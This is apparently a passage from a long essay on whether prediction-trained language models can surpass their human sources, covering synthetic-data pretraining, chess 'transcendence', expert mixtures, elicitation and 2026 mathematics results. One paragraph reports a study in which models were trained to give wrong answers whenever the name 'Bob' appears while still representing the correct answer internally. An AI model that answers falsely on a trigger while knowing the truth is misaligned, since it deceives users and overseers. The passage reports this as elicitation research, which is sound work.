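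Stronger evidence that artificial structure transfers comes from a different group. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write programs that generate strings of abstract symbols, with no English words allowed. They trained a small network on each program's output, trained it further on real text or code, and measured how well it predicted new examples. Claude then rewrote the program, and they kept the new version only if it led to better predictions.

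The networks had only 690,000 parameters and read text one byte at a time. After training on 10,000 Wikipedia documents, networks that had started on data from the optimised programs had a loss of about 2.40 bits per byte. The loss was 2.45 for networks that had started on data from a program the researchers wrote by hand, and 2.48 for networks with no artificial training. Networks that had started on data from a set of previously published generators did slightly worse than those with no artificial training, at 2.51 bits. Artificial data therefore helps only if it has a useful kind of structure.

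The same approach helped with puzzles. The networks trained on several thousand solved examples of each puzzle, and an exact checker then tested their solutions to new ones:

| Starting point | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Stacking 9 to 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised programs | 24.6% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Hand-written program | 17.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| No artificial training | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

The 8-puzzle involves sliding numbered tiles into order, and Sokoban involves pushing boxes onto targets. These scores are far from superhuman, and the results for stacking blocks varied greatly between runs. But the scores show that training on abstract symbols can make a later task much easier to learn.

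To test whether Claude had simply written disguised versions of the puzzles, Gu and colleagues repeated the search for block-stacking programs but told Claude nothing about the task except its programs' scores. None of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, yet the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the problems, about as many as before. The programs found for Sokoban and block stacking also helped networks predict text and code as much as programs chosen for that purpose did. General operations such as nesting brackets, copying and reversing sequences, and keeping track of a changing state seem to account for much of the benefit.

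Gu and colleagues measured epiplexity only after choosing the programs. Across 26 programs, higher epiplexity went with better prediction of Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The final loss on the artificial data had almost no relation to how well Wikipedia text was predicted. Epiplexity was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of three searches, the program from halfway through the search had higher epiplexity than the final one, but the final one led to better predictions.

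The benefit was mainly faster learning. Networks without artificial training typically needed about 3,500 steps on real data to match the optimised networks' results after 2,000. The advantage shrank with longer training and, after a fixed 10,000 steps, was smaller for larger networks, the largest of which had only 3.4 million parameters. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a billion-parameter model that first trained on artificial languages needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same final loss. That suggests the effect persists at larger scales, but learning faster does not by itself give a model skills it could not get from more training on text.

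### From small programs to human text

The experiments with hidden probabilities refute the general claim that a predictor can learn only the procedures that produced its data. The results are harder to apply to human text, because people can do much more than the programs that generated the data in these experiments. A program that draws symbols from a table of probabilities cannot estimate the table when it is missing, but people who write detective novels can usually solve the mysteries in other people's novels.

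Ordinary writing does contain something like the hidden table. Someone who comments online already knows where they grew up, but a model has to infer it. The model can predict the later words better if it works out from the earlier ones that the writer is Scottish. Every document gives it some practice at such inferences, so it could become better at them than any person who has read less. A linguist who studies dialects can also make these inferences, so whether the model overtakes the linguist depends on how much more accuracy it can gain and how much compute that takes.

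Text also records processes that no writer controls, such as the weather. Newspapers have printed daily temperatures and air pressures for many cities. A model that predicts those tables is in a similar position to the direct model of rule 54. It cannot simulate the atmosphere, but it can lower its loss by learning how weather systems move. It might find regularities that forecasters have missed, since the weather produced the numbers, not the forecasters. That depends on whether there is a shortcut. The counting method in the Markov chains took little compute to learn, while inferring the hidden cells of rule 30 took exponentially more, and nobody can tell in advance which case a scientific problem resembles.

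Human text also contains far more regularities that compete to reduce a model's loss. In the artificial experiments, nearly all of the loss that training could still remove came from the hidden cells or the hidden probabilities, so a network had little else to learn. A table of temperatures, like the flat-Earth society's ships' logs, is a tiny part of a library, so it has little effect on a model's average loss.

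## Can a model of many people outperform the best of them?

Human text has many authors, who make different mistakes. A model trained on all their writing might cancel out the mistakes and do better than any one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen and gave the first controlled demonstration, using chess models trained only on games between weak players.

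Like the imitation argument, they assume an ideal model that copies the writers' probabilities exactly. They change only how one picks an answer from those probabilities.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

Suppose the training data comes from k experts. (Zhang and colleagues use this word for anyone who supplies data, however unskilled.) Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). For each example, we draw an input, pick one of the experts at random and record that expert's answer. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest log loss is the average of the experts,

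f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Let R(f) be the average score that f's answers earn on some set of test inputs. Transcendence then means that

R(model) > max R(fᵢ), over all experts i.

A model that samples from the exact average, f̄, cannot outperform the best expert. Sampling from f̄ is the same as picking an expert at random and using that expert's answer, so the model's score is the average of the experts' scores. If three experts are right on 50%, 60% and 70% of questions, the model is right on 60%.

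The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given input. This is rarely true of ordinary text. For example, lawyers write most of the text about law.

### What a lower temperature changes

People who use language models often set a temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely answers, and as τ approaches zero the model always gives the most likely one.

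Suppose two chess players each find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one of them moves a knight and loses it, and the other does the same with a bishop. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. If both players had the same weakness, the model would instead give a single blunder 60%. The chance that the model plays the best move depends on the temperature:

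| Temperature | Two different blunders (30% each) | One shared blunder (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Top choice only | 100% | 0% |

(The formula in "Transcendence" uses e^(p/τ) in place of the usual p^(1/τ), which would give 58% instead of 90%, but the top choice is the same.)

A model trained on two players can play the best move every time, even when it is neither player's favourite. Always choosing the model's most likely move works like a vote in which each expert splits their vote among the moves according to how likely they are to play each one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outscores the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures exactly when always choosing its most likely move would do so.

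They give two cases where this always happens. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random instead. The random picks are spread over all the possible answers, so the right answer remains the most common, and a model can outperform the only person it learned from by always choosing it. In the other, each expert knows part of the subject and guesses on the rest. For example, ten players might each understand a different one of ten equally common kinds of position and choose at random among 30 legal moves in the others. Each player would find the best move 13% of the time. In every position, a model trained on all ten would give the best move a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so its top choice would always be right.

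### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion. They removed every player rated above 1000 for one model, above 1300 for another and above 1500 for a third. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them.

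The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their input never included the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though a later passage gives a rating closer to 1450 for the 1000 model. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

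Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Over 100 games, the researchers compared the moves the 1000 model played at a temperature of 0.001 with those it might have played at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, so a model that avoids those blunders gains a great deal even if it plays no better the rest of the time.

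The comparison with a vote is inexact because almost every position after about move 15 is new, so the model has no record of what other players did in it. The model must estimate how those players would vote, which requires it to treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this in the networks' internal representations, where positions that one side was clearly winning tended to lie near each other.

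### Why the strongest of the three did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' games are less diverse. They looked at positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. On this account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where few positions recur, and three models are too few to separate the effect of diversity from that of everything else that changes with skill.

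An earlier series of chess networks, Maia, casts some doubt on this explanation. Each version imitates players in a narrow band of ratings. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every version plays above its band, including the one that imitates players rated around 1900, because playing against it is like playing against a committee of the players it imitates. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, say Maia inspired their work, which they describe as the first systematic study of the effect. They note that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at about 1500.

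Maia receives the board position as input, so reading games as text may have held the 1500 model back. But the format and the size of the network cannot be the whole explanation. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess transformer that beat the 1500 model by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws. It beat Chess-GPT, which also has about 50 million parameters and reads games as characters, by only 123 wins to 34, with 43 draws. These results put Chess-GPT about 200 rating points above the 1500 model.

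Zhang and Malach put the average player at around 1500, so these models outplayed the people they were trained on but remained far below superhuman level. The caps also removed a difficulty that a model of all human players would face, which is that amateurs vastly outnumber grandmasters. If 95% of the players who reach a position make the same natural-looking mistake and only the strongest 5% avoid it, the model's top choice will be the mistake. To play like the strongest players, the model would have to infer the player's strength from the earlier moves.

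Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers. This result fits the theory but does not demonstrate transcendence, because the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### Shared mistakes

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), for a majority vote to work well on questions with two possible answers, the voters must be right more often than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But writers influence one another through what they read, so they make more of the same errors.

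*Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem on how much damage shared errors do. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common, such as a textbook they all used or a misleading detail in the question. Let p(S) be the chance that any one of them is right under those circumstances, and suppose that their remaining errors are independent. As the number of voters grows,

Pr[majority wrong] → Pr[p(S) < 1/2].

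For example, suppose that a fifth of all questions contain a trap, and that people are right 30% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest. Each person is then right on 78% of questions overall. An unlimited number of them, voting together, would get every trap question wrong and every other question right, for a score of 80%. If they were instead 78% accurate on every question, a large enough crowd would hardly ever be wrong.

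Extra voters add little if their votes are correlated. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, then n voters give as steady a result as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million people are worth no more than ten.

In committees of language models, shared errors can leave the majority less accurate than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of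 28 language models on four tasks and concludes that even a very large committee would keep making some mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be more alike than people's. But people share errors too, and when a misconception is popular, a model trained on human writing repeats it more often at a lower temperature.

### Long chains of ordinary steps

Averaging can turn an answer that people give fairly often into one that the model always gives, but it cannot supply an answer that nobody gives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find novel solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

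Their caution is right for a single answer, but less clearly right for a task with many steps. Suppose a player finds an adequate move 90% of the time, with mistakes at random points. The chance of 40 adequate moves in a row is about 1.5%. A model that always plays the majority's choice would make all 40 in every game, as long as the majority is right in each position. The same might be true of a long calculation or proof, if most competent people would get each step right but almost nobody would get through all of them without a slip. The model could then reach a result that no writer had reached, although a single step that most people get wrong would stop it.

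Zhang and colleagues mention a different approach in an appendix. Decision Transformer, a model from 2021, trained on sequences of actions labeled with how well they had turned out. When its developers asked for a better outcome than any in the data, it sometimes produced one. This resembles telling a chess model at the start of a game that White wins, and both depend on how well the model generalizes.

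### Experts on an invented world

It is hard to find out what each writer of ordinary text knew. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided this problem by creating a fictional world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The network contained about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, who each held some true facts and some false ones, wrote short paragraphs containing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and tested whether they could complete the true facts.

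They distinguish three ways of outperforming the experts, which they call denoising, selection and generalization. Denoising averages out the experts' errors, as in the chess experiment. To test it, they gave each expert a random share of the true facts and replaced the rest with random falsehoods. With 100 experts who were each right on 20% of the facts, GPT-2 got over 80% right when it always gave its top choice. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to 20%.

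These weak experts can produce a strong model because they make different errors. About 20 of the 100 name a person's place of death correctly, while the other 80 name many different places. The method would fail on a question with only four possible answers, because each wrong answer would then get about 27 of the 80 wrong statements, more than the 20 for the right answer.

### Writers who keep to what they know

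Selection means answering each question as the people who know the subject would. It can work even if everyone else shares a misconception, as long as the experts write enough of the text on their subject.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 20% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 55%. If each writes half the text in each field, a model trained on that text and sampled at a temperature of 1 also scores 55%, consistent with the proof about exact copies. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. It outperforms both experts at the same temperature because most of the text in each field now comes from the expert in that field.

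Abreu and colleagues prove that sampling from a mixture of two experts, a and b, can lead to transcendence only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) · (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. In other words, the better-informed expert must tend to write more. This is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more about both fields, no mixture of the two could beat the lawyer.

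The experiment divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. At the strictest setting, experts never wrote about areas where all their beliefs were false, while at the loosest they stated a fifth of the facts in such areas. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own areas. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the non-experts in an area repeated the same falsehoods or different ones. If they were different, averaging may explain part of the model's accuracy.

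A model may also be able to learn which writers are reliable without any labels for quality. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on answers from annotators of varying skill. The training data identifies who gave each answer but not how good it is. The method treats each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and learns how much weight to give each annotator. This relies on mistakes being random. Annotators who shared a misconception would agree with each other, so they might look like experts.

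Selection can give a model a wider range than any individual, and Kulveit called GPT-4 superhuman in this sense. But on any single question, selection gives an answer that some expert already knew. To beat the best specialist in a field, the model still has to average out that specialist's mistakes or combine what several people know.

### Answers that no expert could give

Abreu and colleagues use "generalization" to mean answering questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a fictional film's screenplay, and another might know which award that person had won. Neither could say which award the film's screenwriter had won, but a model trained on data from both might.

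They trained a language model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included 80,000 two-step facts that an individual expert could have put together alone, so that the model would learn the form of the questions. They then asked it about 65,000 questions that each needed facts from two experts:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: the most common answer to questions of that type | 20% |
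| Ordinary training | 34% |
| Single facts in more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate name first | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so its errors usually came from failing to combine them. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do much better. Writing down the intermediate name helps because it splits the question into two parts, each of which some expert could have answered. Abreu and colleagues therefore reclassify this case as selection.

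Training might lead a model to combine facts because this can be simpler than memorising every combination. A model could memorise each two-step fact, which takes one entry per fact. Or it could store only the single facts and look up two of them in turn, which takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed amount for the lookup method. If the training text contains more two-step facts than that total, the second option is simpler, and it also works for new questions. A learner that always found the simplest solution would then answer everything correctly. In the experiment, the 80,000 two-step facts outnumbered the 54,500 single ones, yet the model got only 34% right. Either the lookup method takes up a lot of room, or training did not find the simplest solution.

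These results are modest, but they show a model answering questions that could not be answered from any single one of its sources. The model that located Paris from scattered distances did the same. Combining facts has no fixed limit like the one on averaging, because the answer to one question can be used to answer the next, though in practice each extra step adds another chance of error. A person who had read all the paragraphs could also have answered the questions, so any advantage over people must come from reading more than a person can or making fewer mistakes over a long chain.

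Abreu and colleagues note that their three categories leave out skill discovery, where a model acquires a skill that it did not get by combining what its sources knew. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) comes closer to this. It withholds from training one pattern based on exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. Several standard methods that predict from similar examples provably get the missing pattern wrong every time, but a two-layer transformer got it right. The paper concludes that this refutes the view that transformers can only interpolate between their training examples. The result counts against that view, but any programmer knows exclusive-or, so the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer trained on human text would find a rule that people have missed.

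## Does superhuman prediction become superhuman performance?

Language models already predict human text much better than people do. But a low log loss doesn't guarantee the correct answers and working programs that users want.

### How well people predict text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on ordinary web pages. In the first experiment, 60 people read a passage one token at a time, guessing each next token before seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

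Log loss depends on the probability of the right token, not just on the first guess, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore compared two tokens at a time, one from the original text and one that a small model had proposed, and said how likely each was. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

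h(y) = 1 / Σ (h(x) / h(y)), summed over all tokens x.

For example, if y seems twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as another, and nothing else is possible, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and h(y) is 57%. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten alternatives per passage. People again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable than the first because the calculation assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, players could choose from only 11 values, and some found the scoring confusing.

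An obvious objection is that the players were beginners. We call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained since childhood, but nobody trains to guess tokens. Tokens are also hard for people to guess because many are fragments of words. In the 2024 version of their paper, Shlegeris and colleagues separately compare people and models on whole-word tokens and find a considerably smaller gap. They think that some people could beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones.

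Reading is a better test in this respect, because adults have practised it for most of their lives. People read a word faster when they can predict it, so researchers compare the time readers spend on each word with a model's log loss on that word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that this is because current models easily predict many words that readers find hard.

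They attribute the difference to memory. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo", but a model probably can. A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens and can reproduce some passages after seeing them only a few times. Models can also access every earlier word of the current text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words a probability close to 1, while people recall them less accurately.

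Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary, and reading speed depends on more than prediction. Still, the reading studies support the same conclusion as the guessing game, and their participants didn't have to play an unfamiliar game. The studies also suggest that much of the models' advantage is the kind a person could gain from an encyclopaedia and a perfect memory of the page.

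### Good predictors that write badly

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M predict the next token better than people do, but they write much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate the probability of every possible one. A model can therefore lower its loss without getting better at writing, as in the example of the novelist's commas.

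In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Ward A gives the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model would check whether it continues with "Kenya", but log loss weights the model's predictions of "rainy" and "capital" just as heavily.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tokens in an article carry the argument and the rest are routine. A small model has a loss of 2 bits on each routine token and 8 on each important one, while a person has losses of 3 and 5. The model's total loss is 2,600 bits and the person's is 3,200, so the model is better overall even though the person is far better on the important tokens.

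Some evidence suggests that real text divides in this way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) cites a study in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Across models, loss on those tokens correlated at about −0.96 with performance on long-document tasks, meaning that models with lower loss tended to perform better. Loss on the other 91% was almost unrelated to performance. This result covers one type of task, but it shows how average loss can hide the part of prediction that is useful.

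We could instead compare whole articles, but that test has the opposite bias, in favor of people. If the standard is the distribution of articles people write, people meet it by definition, and a model can at best tie them.

### Whether errors build up

A model that predicts each token well may still fail over a long answer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has argued that this makes language models a dead end. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

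(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, about 37% of 1,000-token answers are free of errors. Halving the error rate raises this to 61%, but only 37% of 2,000-token answers are then error-free. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the algebra is sound and the dispute is about the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

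Recovery makes the biggest difference. A comment in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* notes that a model can write a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose the chance of going off track is 0.001 per token, as before, but a model that is off track has a 5% chance per token of getting back. In the long run it will be on track

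0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) = 98%

of the time, however long the answer is. Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits real systems better, but has no results yet.

Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the constant error rate. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, from the rest, which have a much lower error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are always right, the answer is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, accuracy still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They haven't measured that, and the 9% figure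 gives no particular reason to believe it.

Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in the text they are reading. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve this, but deleting all but the most recent steps helped considerably. That remedy works only when the later steps don't depend on what was deleted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a simple formula, in which the failure rate at step t is

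q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹,

where q is the rate at the first step and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.01, the failure rate reaches 0.27% by step 100. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

LeCun's formula can still hold if e counts only errors that the model can't undo. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses such a definition, under which an answer has gone wrong only when the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't reach the right one. But e is then no longer the rate at which the model picks bad tokens. It may be far smaller, and it also depends on how well the model finds its mistakes.

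People can also make an error at any step, and they complete long proofs by rereading their work and correcting mistakes. Ordinary pretraining gives a model limited practice at correction, because authors usually remove their mistakes before they publish. A low sampling temperature prevents some errors, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for catching others. Completing a long task does differ from predicting one token, but the argument doesn't establish a limit on the length of task a model can complete.

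### Reasoning for the writer or through the writer

A model can arrive at even a single correct prediction in either of the two ways Christiano distinguished in his reply to Yudkowsky. It might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or it might get its useful results from that prediction.

Suppose the text is a doctor's notes on a patient, and the next words are the diagnosis. To predict them, a model might work out the disease from the symptoms and then estimate whether this doctor would recognize it. Alternatively, it might have learned how doctors write when they think through a case. It would then write the same way, one plausible step after another, and reach the right diagnosis because the doctors' method is right.

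A model that reasons through the writer is limited to steps people know how to take, though it may take more of them, or make fewer mistakes, than any one person. A model that reasons for the writer can use patterns that no doctor has put into words. But this knowledge may not appear in what it writes if it predicts that the doctor will miss the diagnosis.

Christiano thinks models have learned a lot that people haven't about how news stories turn out, but that imitating human steps is more useful for most economically valuable work.

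### Forecasting the results of experiments

In some tasks, a good prediction of the text is itself the useful output. Yudkowsky mentioned predicting the results sections of scientific papers, and Luo and colleagues tested a version of this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

Researchers took abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result. The altered version might say that activity in some part of the brain fell when it had risen. Models and neuroscientists had to pick the original. The researchers calculated each model's log loss on both versions and counted the version with the lower loss as its choice, so the models didn't have to answer a question or explain anything. The models averaged about 81%, while 171 neuroscientists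 averaged about 63%. Counting only answers from those with the most expertise in the topic raised the human score to about 66%.

The models might have seen the abstracts in training, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that they had memorised them. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods. In a follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love guarded better against memorisation by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on neuroscience papers from earlier years. This model roughly matched the experts at forecasting results, though a network that small could not write a sensible paper.

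In another follow-up, the same group trained networks on scientific text with the characters in reverse order, and these networks also outperformed the experts. They are very unlikely to have done so by retracing a scientist's reasoning from hypothesis to result, so this is good evidence that networks can predict what a scientist wrote through reasoning different from the scientist's.

The experiments have three weaknesses as evidence of superhuman science. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, so their wording may reveal it, and a model might be better than a person at noticing such clues. Choosing between two results is also much easier than thinking of an experiment worth doing. Finally, the neuroscientists had no reason to be good at the task, since they don't normally guess which of two abstracts is real.

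Other groups have found similar results with different designs. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 further on several thousand past comparisons between research ideas and let it look up related papers. They then gave it descriptions of two ideas and asked which had worked better in tests. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Strong models without the extra training also did no better than chance. The training may have taught the model something new or drawn out something it had already learned.

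### Drawing out what a model has learned

Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to show an ability it has but doesn't ordinarily use. It is needed because a model trained to continue text will match the quality of the text it is continuing.

Adam Karvonen demonstrated this in 2024 with Chess-GPT, the small network that learned chess from written games. It won about 70% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, but only about 17% when the games began with a series of random moves. Players who open with random moves are usually bad at chess, so a good predictor should predict more bad moves. Karvonen had found a direction in the network's internal values that distinguished strong players' games from weak players'. When he pushed the values toward strong play, the network won 43% of the games with random openings, which shows that it already had at least part of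 the missing skill.

A user can sometimes get the same effect by describing an expert at the start of the prompt, but this works only if the training text contains such experts. For a superhuman ability there is no expert to describe and nobody to write model answers. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way round this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by letting a weak model stand in for the human teacher. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured

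(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On a set of standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's. GPT-4 did better than a copy of its teacher, contrary to the imitation argument, because it already had a good grasp of these tasks from pretraining. The labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. The student recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two answers ChatGPT's users would prefer.

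Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, people can do all of these tasks, and the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing them. A superhuman ability might lie deeper in the network and be harder to bring out. Second, a future model might predict its human teachers' mistakes so well that it reproduces them, whereas GPT-4 may have had no easy way to predict GPT-2's.

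Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied that second problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in a question and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal values for Alice's questions and applied it to Bob's. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, it recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between the two sets of questions. The models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, much like Yudkowsky's actress. But the researchers had introduced these errors through brief additional training, and a model that learned to predict mistaken people from the start might not represent the right answer in a way that is as easy to recover.

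A later experiment did bring out an ability beyond that of human labelers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label a set of examples itself. They searched for the set of labels in which the model could best predict each label from all the others, then trained the model on that set. One task was to tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. People were right about 60% of the time and the trained model about 80%, as often as a model trained on the correct labels.

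Pretraining directly rewards working out who the writer is, since this helps to predict the next word in every sentence. The method failed when the researchers wanted labels that followed an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that distinction stand out. The method can therefore bring out a superhuman skill only if the model has already learned it through prediction, and researchers can confirm that the method has done so only where they can check the answers independently.

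## How much of today's performance comes from prediction alone?

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. Mathematics is a good place to look for superhuman skill, because the axioms imply the answers and a computer can check a proof. But developers trained these systems with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the systems reasoned at great length before answering, so their results do not show how much prediction alone contributed.

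### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), OpenAI provided funding for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Because the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers, a score near 100% shows that one system can do what many specialists can do between them, but not that it can solve problems that none of them could.

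Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more direct test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, 652 of them unsolved, and chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in the proof-checking language Lean and the checker accepted it. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more.

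The models could not have memorised these solutions, because nobody knew any of them. The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low, since a short argument can be very long in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

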